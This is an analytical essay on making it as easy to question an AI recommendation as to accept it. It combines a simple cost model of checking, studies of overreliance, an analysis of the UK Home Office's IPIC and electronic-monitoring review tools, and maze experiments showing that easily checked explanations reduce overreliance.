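# Making it as easy to question an AI recommendation as to accept it

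## What accepting, checking and rejecting each cost

Many organisations use AI systems that recommend a decision and leave a person to approve it. Government caseworkers review recommendations about benefits and visas, doctors review warnings about prescriptions, and programmers review the commands that a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software) proposes to execute. The organisation relies on these reviewers to catch the system's mistakes. Whether they do depends on their skill and attention, and on how much work it takes to disagree. Accepting often takes one click, while disagreeing can take a search through a file, a written justification and a supervisor's signature. Designers have tried to narrow this difference with challenge mechanisms, which are features or procedures that let a person query, test, reject or appeal a recommendation.

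A hypothetical caseworker in a benefits office receives a recommendation to suspend a claimant's payments. Three costs affect what the caseworker does next. The acceptance cost is the time and effort needed to approve the recommendation without examining it, here a click. The checking cost is the time and effort needed to find out whether it is right, which might mean opening the file, comparing payslips with declared income and perhaps phoning an employer. The rejection cost is everything that follows from saying no: extra screens, written reasons, a manager's approval, and the blame the caseworker expects if the recommendation turns out to have been right.

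Checking a recommendation and rejecting it need different fixes, though people often treat both as "the effort of disagreeing". A link from the recommendation to the relevant payslip makes checking easier but doesn't shorten the rejection form. If the form were removed, a caseworker who can't make sense of the file would still need help with checking.

### Three versions of equal effort

Equal effort is the design aim that questioning a recommendation should take the reviewer no more work than accepting it. The aim has at least three versions, some more demanding than others.

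Equal steps means that accepting and rejecting a recommendation take the same number of clicks, screens and approvals, which anyone can verify by counting. A tool used in UK immigration enforcement fails this test because officials can accept with one click but must write reasons to reject. But the test doesn't count the effort of checking a recommendation, which can involve reading forty pages of evidence even when accepting and rejecting take one click each.

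"Equal reasons" means that reviewers have the same duty to explain their decision whether they accept or reject a recommendation. An office can require reasons for both decisions or for neither. Requiring them for both slows down reviewers who accept a recommendation without reading it, though perhaps not by much, because a caseworker who agrees can copy the system's explanation. A caseworker who disagrees still has to write an argument.

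Equal total effort, the strictest version, requires that a justified rejection take no more effort than accepting a recommendation unread. Accepting unread takes one click, while a justified rejection takes a check and then the rejection itself. Even if the office reduces the rejection to one click, the check remains, because nobody can know that a recommendation is wrong without looking at something. An office can therefore approach equal total effort but not quite reach it while accepting unread stays quick.

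Designers can make a recommendation easier to question by putting the evidence next to it or removing the form required to challenge it. They can also make it harder to accept by adding a delay, a question or a required explanation. Chen and Schmidt (2024), in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction*, use "positive friction" for deliberate obstacles of this sort, such as the prompt on X (then Twitter) that asked people to read an article before sharing it. Friction could in principle remove the whole difference in effort, but only by making it as slow to accept a recommendation unread as to check it properly, and then the recommendation would no longer save any time.

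### When a check is worth the reviewer's time

Simple algebra shows how the three costs interact. Let *a* be the cost of accepting, *v* the cost of checking and *r* the cost of rejecting. Let *p* be the chance that the recommendation is wrong, and *d* the chance that a check finds an error if there is one. Let *L* be the time the caseworker loses to the complaint, the correction and the conversation with a manager after accepting a wrong recommendation.

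A caseworker who accepts unread pays for the click and, some of the time, for the mistake. A caseworker who checks first pays *v*, then pays *r* if the check turns up an error and *a* if it does not, and still suffers *L* when the check misses an error. The expected costs are:

Accept unread: a + p·L

Check first: v + p·d·r + (1 − p·d)·a + p·(1 − d)·L

Most of the terms cancel on subtraction, and checking is the cheaper course when

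v < p·d·[L − (r − a)]

The term in square brackets is what the caseworker gains by catching one error, which is the avoided loss minus the extra trouble of rejecting instead of accepting. The factor p·d is how often the caseworker gets that gain. People do seem to reason in roughly this way. In maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that participants weighed the effort of checking against the stakes.

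Suppose 5 percent of recommendations are wrong (p = 0.05) and a check finds four errors in five (d = 0.8). Suppose also that a wrong acceptance takes up 10 minutes of the caseworker's time, a rejection takes 5 minutes and an acceptance takes 5 seconds. The right-hand side is then 0.05 × 0.8 × 5.08 minutes, or about 12 seconds, and checking saves the caseworker time only if it takes less than that. If the office makes rejection as quick as acceptance, the limit doubles to 24 seconds, but that doesn't help if a real check takes 4 minutes.

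The 4-minute check becomes worthwhile when the chance of error is higher. The table gives the longest check worth making at two error rates.

| Chance that the recommendation is wrong | Rejecting takes 5 minutes | Rejecting takes 5 seconds, like accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 12 seconds | 24 seconds |
| 50 percent | 2 minutes 2 seconds | 4 minutes |

If the office sends the caseworker only cases with *p* above 0.5, and has also made rejection quick, a 4-minute check is worthwhile. If rejection still takes 5 minutes, *p* would have to exceed 0.98.

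The formula assumes that a caseworker who checks never rejects a right recommendation. Because 95 percent of recommendations are right, even rare false alarms add up. If checking led the caseworker to reject one right recommendation in fifty, the time spent on those rejections would use up almost half of the 12 seconds, before counting any harm from the wrong decisions.

The formula also compares checking only with unread acceptance. Once rejecting is as easy as accepting and most of the selected recommendations are wrong, the caseworker can instead save effort by rejecting everything unread. With these figures, that beats checking unless a wrong rejection is worse for the caseworker than a wrong acceptance.

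Making acceptance slower has the same effect on the condition as making rejection faster, because only the difference between the two times matters. But it takes far more of reviewers' time. If every acceptance took 5 minutes, 200 acceptances would take nearly 17 hours instead of 17 minutes. It is better to slow only the reviewers who accept without looking, for example with a question that anyone who has opened the file can answer at once. This also gives reviewers a stronger reason to check, because checking spares them the delay on every case, not only on the few that contain a detectable error. A one-minute delay of this kind would raise the 24-second limit to 84 seconds.

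### A queue of 200 cases

The organisation usually bought the system to increase throughput, the number of decisions completed in a given time. If the caseworker receives 200 recommendations a day, checking them all at 4 minutes each takes 13.3 hours, which is longer than a working day. Checking a selected tenth takes 80 minutes.

Checking only 20 of the 200 cases works only if the selection is very good. At a 5 percent error rate, the queue contains about ten errors, and the selected cases reach an average *p* of 0.5 only if they include all ten. If only five are selected, *p* falls to 0.25, the longest check worth making falls to 2 minutes, and the other five errors go through unchecked among the remaining 180 cases.

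In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) estimated what share of an AI tool's output a reviewer would have to inspect to keep the remaining errors at 1 percent. Ahuja tested four AI models in three set-ups on six document tasks from regulated finance, such as extracting fund terms and reconciling balances. When the tool gave no indication of confidence, the share was 100 percent, because the reviewer had no basis for skipping anything. Requiring the tool to cite its sources and state its confidence cut the share to 49 percent. Having the tool also check its own work cut it to 44 percent and took about twice as long.

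These savings did not always hold up on new cases. The set-up with citations and confidence stayed within the error limit in 17 of 20 configurations, and the self-checking one in 16 of 20. On one task with real fund filings, Ahuja found that stated confidence was almost no help in predicting correctness, scoring 0.520 where 0.5 is chance. Selecting cases by confidence misses the errors a system makes confidently, and a task like that one may have many of them.

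An experiment with people gave more encouraging results. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), online participants judged whether statements were true, with the help of a probability from GPT-4o. When they judged every statement, they averaged 44.6 seconds per statement and got 72.3 percent right. In another condition, the software decided the cases where it was confident, and participants judged only those it gave a probability of truth between 0.33 and 0.69. Average time per statement fell by 24.5 seconds, counting the automated cases as zero, and accuracy rose to 74.9 percent.

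Selection improved both speed and accuracy here, partly because participants had been doing worse than the AI on the cases where it was confident. They also spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it was evenly split, but they were right only 62 percent of the time when it was evenly split. The cases with the highest *p* may have a low *d*, which would make the worked example above too generous. With a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the best division of labour would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving all of them to the AI.

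### The reviewer's loss and everyone else's

*L* is the caseworker's own loss. If a claimant is wrongly suspended, the caseworker loses 10 minutes, while the claimant can lose a month's income.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) builds this difference into a model of a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how carefully to check the result. The model's "verification surplus" has the same form as the condition above. It is the chance that the AI is wrong, times the chance that a check finds the error, times the worker's net gain from redoing the task, minus the cost of checking. In the model, the worker's second attempt may also fail, so checking is worth less to people who could not have done the task well themselves.

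In an illustrative setting from Huang and colleagues, turning a failure into a success is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. Because the worker gains less, even one with perfectly accurate beliefs can skip checks that the institution would want. Huang and colleagues also show that a small difference in checking ability can determine whether a worker verifies the AI's output or passes it on unread.

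*L* also determines how often a system can be wrong before anyone checks it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which each further minute is slightly less likely to find the error, and derives an error rate below which checking is not worthwhile. This threshold is the average time needed to find an error, divided by the time needed to deal with a missed error minus the time needed to repair one that is found. If finding an error takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10 and dealing with a missed one takes 600, the threshold is about 0.85 percent. Some of those 600 minutes fall on other people. If the reviewer bears only 60 of them and considers only those, the threshold rises to 10 percent, and a system that is wrong one time in eleven goes unchecked.

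In Lijo's model, a more accurate AI speeds up the work above the threshold, but about as many errors slip through as before because the reviewer responds to fewer errors by checking less. Making the output easier to check lowers the threshold itself, so fewer errors slip through. The exact result depends on the assumed shape of the search and on the reviewer knowing the true error rate, but it gives some reason to spend money on evidence links rather than on another point of accuracy.

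Reviewers may well not know the system's error rate. In the same example, someone who believes the system is ten times more reliable than it is can spend about 12 fewer minutes on each task but lose 33.5 minutes once the consequences of missed errors are counted. Someone who underestimates its reliability by the same factor loses about 7 minutes. Lijo tested the prediction with an AI model as the reviewer and no human participants. When told that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they really did, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when it was told the true rate.

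### The recommendation as a default

Rejecting a recommendation can be costly even in an office with no rejection form. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) start from the observation that a recommendation both gives the decision-maker information and sets a default that is costly to depart from.

Their model has a decision-maker who chooses between a safe and a risky action, for instance a judge who can detain or release a defendant. Detaining someone who would have behaved well costs *c*₁, and releasing someone who goes on to offend costs *c*₂. With no recommendation, the judge should release the defendant whenever the chance that they will offend is at most *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂). If the two costs are equal, this threshold is one half.

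Now an algorithm recommends detention. The judge takes the information in the recommendation into account, as a good judge should. But a release that goes wrong now carries an additional loss, Δ, because it went against the advice. The judge releases only if the chance of a bad outcome is at most

c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ)

With both ordinary costs at 1 and Δ at 2, the cut-off drops from one half to one quarter. The judge then keeps a defendant with a 40 percent chance of a bad outcome in jail, even though that estimate already includes the algorithm's information and favours release under the original cut-off. Information that only the judge had goes unused. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings, giving any recommendation leads to worse decisions than giving none. The distortion is largest in uncertain cases, because a judge who is sure of the outcome is not worried about making a mistake.

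One source of Δ could be institutional. A doctor who departs from accepted practice and harms a patient is more exposed to a malpractice suit than one who followed it, and a manager can more easily explain a bad hire if the assessment favoured the candidate. The exposure is often lopsided, since few people will investigate an unnecessary detention or test. Another source could be loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, if people judge losses and gains relative to the recommended action. An organisation that wants more checking might try to raise *L* by holding reviewers to account for errors, but if its managers look mainly at the decisions that went against the system, they raise *r* instead.

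In a variant of the model, every departure from the advice carries a flat cost, whether or not it turns out badly. This variant most closely matches a compulsory form and the term (r − a) in the checking condition. In it, the decision-maker may follow advice while knowing for certain that it is wrong. The checking condition gives the same result when (r − a) is larger than *L*, because the bracket turns negative and no check is worth making, however quick.

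In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. Albright reads this as consistent with recommendations changing what judges risk by making certain decisions, in addition to giving them predictions. A judge inclined to release a defendant can point to the recommendation if the release goes wrong.

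Several design ideas follow from the model. If reviewers are too ready to follow recommendations for a particular action, the system should recommend it less often than would be best if they treated its advice purely as information, because each such recommendation keeps them from using some of what they know. The system can also have a third output, "don't know", which gives the reviewer no default to go against. If it displays a risk score instead of a recommendation, it can withhold middling scores, which give little information about the right action but still push the reviewer toward one. Hiding these scores can help because they affect what the reviewer stands to lose from each choice as well as what the reviewer believes, whereas hiding a score from a perfectly rational reviewer could only do harm.

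A later experiment gives the approach some support. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) had people make 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with different recommendation algorithms. The best one was based on the assumption that advice changes only the decisions people are unsure about. People using it did better than both people without help and the best algorithm alone. This outcome is uncommon; in a review of 53 studies cited in the paper, the assisted human came first in only 16. All these remedies adjust the advice to how hard it is to depart from a recommendation, whereas equal effort tries to make departing easier.

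### Names for the mistakes

Researchers call accepting a wrong recommendation overreliance and rejecting a right one underreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured these errors and distinguishes both from trust, which is an attitude. A person can distrust a system and still have to rely on it.

Two tendencies can produce these errors. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available evidence against it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to distrust or reject algorithmic advice even when it is good. But the errors often occur without either tendency. The workers in Huang and colleagues' model have no bias, and they overrely on the AI because checking isn't worth the effort. Agarwal and colleagues found that their participants gave the AI too little weight because they were overconfident in their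 own information, and that they had almost no undue distrust of the AI. Training people to resist automation bias will do little for a caseworker who faces a 4-minute check worth 24 seconds.

We also can't learn much from acceptance rates, as Raees and Papangelis point out about measures of simple agreement. Suppose our caseworker accepts 190 of the day's 200 recommendations, and 190 of the 200 are right. The caseworker may have rejected the ten wrong ones, or may have rejected ten right ones and accepted all the wrong ones.

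## UK immigration enforcement: one click to accept, written reasons to reject

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses a system called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend enforcement action against migrants. IPIC applies fixed "business rules" to the department's records, without machine learning, and caseworkers accept or reject its recommendations. The Home Office first piloted it in 2016 and has since added rules for several kinds of action. Some rules appear to identify people to prepare for removal from the UK or to detain when they next report to the authorities. Others identify people whose details the Home Office can share with other departments, which may then charge them for hospital treatment or stop their benefits.

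Much of what the public knows about IPIC comes from Privacy International, a London campaign group. Its *Automating the hostile environment* describes a year of freedom of information requests, and finally a complaint to the regulator, before the Home Office released details of how the tool works. *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office*, the group's legal complaint from August 2025, relies mainly on the training guides the Home Office released. The group opposes the tool, and the Home Office blacked out large parts of the guides, so the legal complaint is more reliable on what the guides tell staff to do than on what staff do.

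### One case, two paths

The Home Office's *IPIC Reference Manual* (2023) covers cases that staff are preparing for removal. A manager first sets filters such as age, nationality and region. IPIC ranks the matching cases by priority, and a caseworker who clicks "Get Next" sees the top one. The screen has tabs for the person's documents, family, vulnerabilities and barriers to removal, such as a pending asylum claim. The caseworker must also check Atlas, a Home Office casework system, and any other relevant database before deciding.

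To accept a recommendation, the caseworker clicks Accept and then Submit, with no explanation required. Clicking Submit confirms that any updates are already in the casework system. To reject, the caseworker clicks Reject, ticks at least one reason from a list, explains it and clicks Confirm. The caseworker should then update other systems where necessary, so that IPIC doesn't recommend the same person again. A caseworker who is unsure can put the case on hold, which also requires a reason.

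| | Accept | Reject | Place on hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason from a list | None | At least one | One |
| Written explanation | None | Listed as a step | Listed as a step |
| Final click | Submit | Confirm | Confirm |
| Time on the tab where staff can change the decision | 5 days | 20 days | No limit |

Caseworkers must give a reason for every choice except accepting the recommendation. A caseworker who suspects a mistake but hasn't found it yet has to fill in as much to put the case on hold as to reject the recommendation, and the manual warns against using holds routinely.

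It's unclear how much work the rejection form adds. The manual lists a written explanation as a step in every rejection, but Privacy International describes the text box as optional. If it is optional, rejecting a removal case takes one more tick than accepting it. Accepting can also create work later. For example, after a caseworker accepts a recommendation to move someone to digital reporting, staff still have to set the person up on that system. If the same caseworker does this, it could offset some of the extra work of rejecting.

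Under all six rule sets that Privacy International examined, caseworkers are asked to explain rejections but not acceptances. For one set, the rules for sharing data with other departments, the guide instructs managers to alert the team behind the business rules if "too many cases have been rejected", without giving a number. This could be a sensible way to find a faulty rule, but caseworkers may conclude that their rejections attract attention and expect even more blame for them. Managers do check a sample of both rejected and accepted cases under these rules.

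In four of the six rule sets, a caseworker has 5 days to withdraw an acceptance and 20 days to withdraw a rejection. Privacy International considers this difference a second "design nudge" toward acceptance. It is probably weaker than the first, because it adds no work when the caseworker decides and changes the outcome only if somebody looks at the case again. The longer period may also have an ordinary reason, since a rejected case can become suitable when a travel document arrives. But under the guide for digital reporting, staff should reverse an acceptance only if they made a mistake, with no such limit on reversing a rejection.

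We also don't know whether action on an accepted case waits until its five days on the tab are over. Privacy International believes it does. The Home Office manual says how long a case stays on the tab, but not that action waits. If action can begin at once, a caseworker who reverses an acceptance on the fourth day may be too late.

### What a higher acceptance rate could mean

The Home Office evaluated an IPIC pilot and gave a redacted summary to the Public Law Project, a legal charity. According to Privacy International, the summary records an "increased accepted rate" compared with the previous way of working. The group sees this as a sign that the design encourages rubber-stamping, especially when the department wants to clear a backlog.

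The rate could also have risen because the recommendations were better. Suppose caseworkers used to accept 60 of every 100 cases colleagues referred, and now accept 80 of every 100 IPIC recommends. If 60 of the old cases and 80 of the new ones were suitable, the caseworkers may be checking as carefully as before. If only 60 of the new ones were suitable, at least 20 of the 80 acceptances are wrong.

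Another possibility is that IPIC removes the obvious rejections before caseworkers see them. According to the Home Office manual, a recommendation drops off the list if the underlying data change and the person no longer meets the criteria. This would raise the acceptance rate without any change in how caseworkers work. Caseworkers might also check less if the system makes fewer errors, as Lijo's model predicts, so both better recommendations and less scrutiny could be behind the increase.

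To tell whether recommendations improved or scrutiny weakened, the Home Office would need to know how many recommendations were unsuitable and how many of those caseworkers caught. Experienced officials could decide a random sample of accepted and rejected cases again from the full file, without seeing IPIC's recommendation or the first decision. If they did this for cases from before and after the pilot, a fall in the share of unsuitable recommendations would suggest that the recommendations had improved. If caseworkers rejected a smaller share of the unsuitable ones after the pilot, that would suggest weaker scrutiny, though the remaining errors might also be harder to spot.

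That still wouldn't show whether the rejection form was responsible. To find out, the Home Office could randomly give some work groups a version that asks for a reason for both accepting and rejecting, or for neither, and compare how many unsuitable cases each group accepts. Logs of whether caseworkers opened the person's Atlas record before accepting would help too.

IPIC's management reports already list each decision, who made it and whether someone later changed it. But a simple count of reversals would make wrong acceptances look rarer than they are, because staff have only 5 days to reverse an acceptance and 20 to reverse a rejection.

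The pilot evaluation also found that users chose "not listed" disproportionately often from the list of rejection reasons, and it recommended changing the list to counter this. Privacy International cites this as evidence that the Home Office knew about the risk of unexplained decisions. The frequent use of "not listed" could mean that the list left out common reasons, or that busy caseworkers had found the quickest way through the form. In the second case, the form is less of an obstacle to rejecting a recommendation than it looks, but it also gives the Home Office little information.

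Caseworkers do reject some recommendations. The law firm Duncan Lewis searched its clients' Home Office files for references to IPIC, and Privacy International describes the rejections the firm found as clear-cut, for instance because the person needed an emergency travel document. Privacy International takes this as a sign of superficial review. This is consistent with caseworkers catching errors that are easy to find and missing those that require them to weigh a person's vulnerability against other factors. But a list of ready-made reasons would make most rejections look clear-cut, and the clients of one law firm are a small and unusual sample.

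### A tool that could not recommend ending monitoring

The Home Office had a related system, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, for people on GPS tags. It covered people on immigration bail who faced deportation, most of them after criminal convictions. The law requires the Home Office to monitor this group electronically unless monitoring would breach their human rights or be impractical. Officials review each person's monitoring every three months.

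Privacy International says that for each review, a caseworker entered details such as missed appointments, failures to charge the tag, and health problems. The tool also calculated a "harm score" from the person's offence, which set a minimum time on each device. Someone with a six-year sentence, for example, would typically spend at least 12 months on an ankle tag and then 30 months on a handheld tracker that requires fingerprint scans several times a day.

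The tool then recommended either keeping the person on the ankle tag (red) or moving them to the handheld tracker (green). It could not recommend ending monitoring. The training guide told caseworkers to consider whether monitoring was still needed, but the tool produced no form for ending it and no standard wording to justify doing so. Keeping the tag was easier. Even if the person had none of the listed high-risk factors, the caseworker could choose "other" from a menu of risks that justified continued monitoring.

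Quality checks seem to have pushed in the same direction. An authorising officer had to approve any decision to move someone off the ankle tag, and could send it back to the caseworker. When the caseworker kept the tag, the guide mentions only a report with the outcome and any feedback. Privacy International concludes that the check could reverse only decisions to loosen monitoring. This is a reasonable reading, but the guide doesn't rule out an officer questioning a decision to keep the tag.

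A caseworker who accepted a green recommendation to loosen monitoring needed an officer's approval, but one who accepted a red recommendation apparently did not. Comparing only the accept and reject buttons would miss this difference. An office that aims for equal effort therefore also has to compare the work each outcome requires.

Officials completed 1,768 quarterly reviews between 22 May and 14 August 2023, when the Home Office says it used the tool in all cases. They kept the ankle tag in 1,542, moved the person to a handheld tracker in 210 and ended monitoring in 16, or 0.9 percent. Privacy International treats the 0.9 percent figure as evidence of defective human review.

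The figure alone can't show that the interface kept people on monitoring. The law imposes a default duty to monitor this group, so even careful reviewers with no tool might rarely end it. The figures may also leave out some of the strongest cases for ending monitoring, because a separate team reviews challenges from tagged people or their lawyers without the tool. The figures don't include the tool's recommendations either, so we can't tell how often caseworkers disagreed with them. The 16 endings show that officials had some way of going beyond the tool's two options, but not how difficult it was.

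A comparison with periods without the tool would be more informative. The Home Office says it first used the tool in November 2022 and dropped it in August 2023 because it "failed to provide the efficiencies envisaged". Officials then returned to manual reviews. If they ended monitoring much more often before or after the tool was used than while it was in use, for people with similar offences and time on the tag, that would strengthen the case that the tool had an effect.

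Whether it stopped in August 2023 is disputed. Another law firm, Wilson Solicitors, received a Home Office letter in May 2024 that mentioned a support tool in a client's review, and Privacy International argues that this contradicts the official account. The date of the review is redacted in the published letter, so the review may have taken place while the tool was still officially in use. But the June 2025 version of the immigration bail policy still said decision-makers might have access to such a tool.

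### The Home Office's position and the regulator

The Home Office says that IPIC helps it decide which cases to work on first, and that officials make the decisions. It told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations. It also pointed out that clicking Accept does not by itself affect anyone's case, since staff still have to enter the action in the main casework systems.

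Privacy International agrees that IPIC does not itself order anyone's removal or set their bail conditions. But it objects that a recommendation can still lead to detention or another serious measure, and that the person affected never learns of the recommendation and so can't answer it. If a caseworker carelessly accepts a wrong recommendation, the officials who handle the case next can correct it by examining the whole file again, but the error may go through if they assume the caseworker has already checked.

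In November 2024 the ICO ruled that the Home Office could withhold the remaining parts of the IPIC documents under the exemption for immigration controls. The ICO also accepted the Home Office's description of IPIC as a tool for prioritising cases. But it was ruling on freedom of information, and did not consider how carefully caseworkers review recommendations or whether their involvement is meaningful enough for data protection law.

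The August 2025 complaint raises those questions and asks the regulator to order the Home Office to stop using personal data in both tools, or at least to bring them into line with the law and tell people how they work. Computer Weekly reported that the Home Office could face a ban. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025), the group's page on the case, lists no decision from the regulator, though one may have been announced elsewhere.

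The ICO's earlier case on GPS tagging is a rough guide to how long the new complaint could take. The regulator began discussing the tagging pilot with the Home Office in August 2022, after Privacy International raised concerns, and issued an enforcement notice in March 2024. The ICO (2024) found that the Home Office had not sufficiently assessed the privacy risks of tracking up to 600 migrants. If the new complaint took as long, a decision would come around March 2027. Even a decision against the Home Office might not affect the accept and reject screens, because it could be based on the privacy notices or risk assessments alone.

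### The case for asking why

According to the Home Office manual, caseworkers' explanations for rejecting recommendations help to find faults in the rules or the data, which is one good reason to require them. If twenty caseworkers write that they rejected recommendations because the same field was out of date, the department can fix the field.

Written reasons for rejecting a recommendation also help with audit. An accepted recommendation already has a reason of sorts on record, because the person met the conditions of a particular rule. If a caseworker rejects a recommendation without explanation, an auditor can't tell why. Having to give a reason can also deter arbitrary rejections, for instance by a caseworker who wants to clear a queue or favours a particular nationality.

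I find the first argument the strongest, but it doesn't justify asking about rejections alone.

Rejections reveal only the errors that caseworkers noticed. When caseworkers accept a mistaken recommendation, they give no explanation, so the Home Office learns least about the cases where both IPIC and the caseworker were wrong. The audit argument has a similar gap, because the rule explains why IPIC selected someone but not whether the caseworker looked at Atlas or considered a recent suicide attempt. Caseworkers can also accept recommendations arbitrarily, and the form does nothing to deter that.

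To detain someone lawfully, officials must weigh how soon removal is likely, the risk to the public and the person's vulnerabilities. Given how serious that decision is, it is also odd to ask caseworkers to explain why they reject detention but not why they agree to it. The Home Office could answer that officials give their reasons later, when they order the detention. That is a fair answer if those officials look at the evidence afresh.

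### Three alternatives

The simplest change would be to require a short reason for accepting a recommendation as well as for rejecting one. If choosing a reason took 10 seconds, a caseworker who accepted 190 cases a day would spend about 32 minutes on it. But everyone might pick the same reason. "Meets the criteria" would be true of almost every recommendation, and the heavy use of "not listed" suggests that some staff will take whatever option is quickest. It would be better to ask for a detail from the file, such as the date of the latest entry about barriers to removal. This would show that the caseworker had opened the record, though not that they had thought about it.

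The Home Office could instead ask for full reasons in a random sample of cases. If a written reason takes 5 minutes and the software requests one after 5 percent of acceptances, the same caseworker would write nine or ten a day. That would take about 48 minutes, compared with nearly 16 hours for all 190. Caseworkers would have some incentive to read every file because they wouldn't know in advance which ones they would have to explain. The request should come before any action begins, and caseworkers should be free to change their minds when they go back to the file.

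Supervisors who checked the sampled cases against the full file could also estimate how many acceptances are wrong, which they can't learn from the current form. If they found 5 errors in 100 sampled acceptances, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 11 percent. An estimate this rough could reveal a serious problem, but it wouldn't be precise enough to compare one caseworker with another.

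Requiring written explanations for only 5 percent of acceptances would leave most of the difference in effort, because the average acceptance would take just 15 seconds longer and every rejection would still need an explanation. Sampling rejections at the same rate would remove the difference, but a caseworker who rejected ten cases a day would then explain only one every two days, and the Home Office would be slower to discover faulty rules. A compromise is to keep a one-tick reason for every decision and require written explanations for a sample of both acceptances and rejections. Even then, a caseworker who believes errors are rare may not think it worth spending several minutes checking a case, for the reasons given under the cost condition.

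Allowing equal time to reverse acceptances and rejections would add no work for caseworkers, but would probably achieve less. If both periods were 5 days, staff would have less time to correct a mistaken rejection. If both were 20 days and the Home Office waited for the period to end before acting, every enforcement action would start 15 days later. The Home Office could avoid most of that delay by keeping acceptances open to change while the case proceeds, until an official detains the person or shares their data. If the periods differ, there is a stronger case for giving acceptances the longer one, because a reversal after detention or data sharing can't undo all the harm, whereas a wrongly rejected case can usually be considered again.

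## The maze experiments: making a recommendation cheaper to check

A caseworker who has no time to examine a file needs a quicker way to check the AI's recommendation. By the early 2020s, several experiments had found that people who saw an AI system's explanation accepted its mistakes at least as often as people who saw only its answer, although explanations are commonly proposed as such a check. Cognitive forcing, in which the interface makes people think before they accept a recommendation, did reduce overreliance.

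Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that the explanations in those experiments had saved people too little work. If reading an explanation takes as long as doing the task, someone who wants to save effort will do neither and accept the answer. They tested this in five studies with 731 online participants.

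### Four exits and a hole in the wall

Participants had to find which of a maze's four possible exits connected to the starting point. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, close to the 83.5 percent accuracy of people working alone in pilot studies. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted. Someone guessing at random would choose the AI's wrong exit 25 percent of the time.

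The size of the maze set the difficulty of the task. Small mazes were 10 × 10 squares, medium ones 25 × 25 and large ones 50 × 50. The researchers first gave the mazes to six people without AI help. They kept a small maze only if all six people solved it, and a medium or large maze only if at least one person got it wrong.

Some participants saw only the AI's suggested exit, while others also saw its route, either as a highlighted line across the maze or as written directions ("left, up, right"). The two explanations contain the same information, but following a line is much quicker than matching each word to a step in the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully would find the mistake.

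Participants first practised with the AI and learned after each maze whether they had been right, so they had a chance to see that the AI made mistakes. They got no feedback during the test. Those who did small and medium mazes completed 30, six of them with a wrong suggestion, and those who did large mazes completed 15. Everyone received a flat $4 for about 20 minutes, except in the studies with bonuses.

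### What reduced overreliance

The table shows the main estimates, each with a range that has a 95 percent probability of containing the true value under the researchers' statistical model. A positive number means less overreliance.

| Change | Maze size | Estimated reduction in overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted route added to the suggestion | Small | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Highlighted route added to the suggestion | Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
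| Highlighted route added to the suggestion | Large | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Highlighted route instead of written directions | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| Highlighted route instead of written directions | Large | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent per correct maze | Large | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

These numbers appear to be differences in log-odds, not percentage points, since each decision is a yes or a no and one estimate in the paper is above 40. On that scale, a reduction of 1.74 divides the odds of accepting a wrong exit by about 5.7. For example, seeing the highlighted route would lower a participant's chance of accepting a wrong exit from 60 percent to about 21 percent.

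Study 1 had 340 participants and compared the suggestion alone with the suggestion plus a highlighted route. The route clearly reduced overreliance only in the large mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also predicted a reduction in the medium mazes, but the range for that estimate includes zero. In an exploratory analysis, participants in the large mazes also chose the correct exit more often when they saw the route.

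The data for the small mazes are too weak to confirm the researchers' prediction of no difference, although the researchers count it as confirmed. The range for the small mazes reaches 2.17, so it doesn't rule out an effect as big as the one in the large mazes. Participants also accepted far fewer wrong exits in the small mazes than in the medium ones, which left less overreliance to reduce.

In Study 2, the researchers gave another 170 people written directions and compared them with the people in Study 1 who had seen the highlighted route. Overreliance was higher with written directions than with highlighted routes in both medium and large mazes. Written directions neither reduced nor increased overreliance compared with the suggestion alone at any size, so they don't seem to have made people more trusting. The comparison with highlighted routes is a little less secure than a fully randomised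 one because the two groups signed up at different times.

Study 3 used large mazes and 31 new participants to test how far overreliance could fall if the mistake was obvious. For 16 of them, the highlighted line stopped where it hit a wall. For the other 15, it continued in blue after the wall, and none of these 15 accepted a wrong exit. Because this group was small, the share of people who would sometimes accept a wrong exit could still be as high as about one in five.

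The blue line also has a practical problem. Software that can change the line's colour at the wall has already detected that the route is impossible, so it should look for another route instead of recommending this one. Warnings like this make more sense when the software can detect that something may be wrong but can't confirm it.

In Study 4, each of 114 participants did half of their large mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer and half for 50 cents. Overreliance was lower with the larger bonus, which fits the condition given earlier that people check more when they lose more by making a mistake. The study also repeated the comparison from Study 1, and the highlighted route again reduced overreliance, this time by an estimated 2.47.

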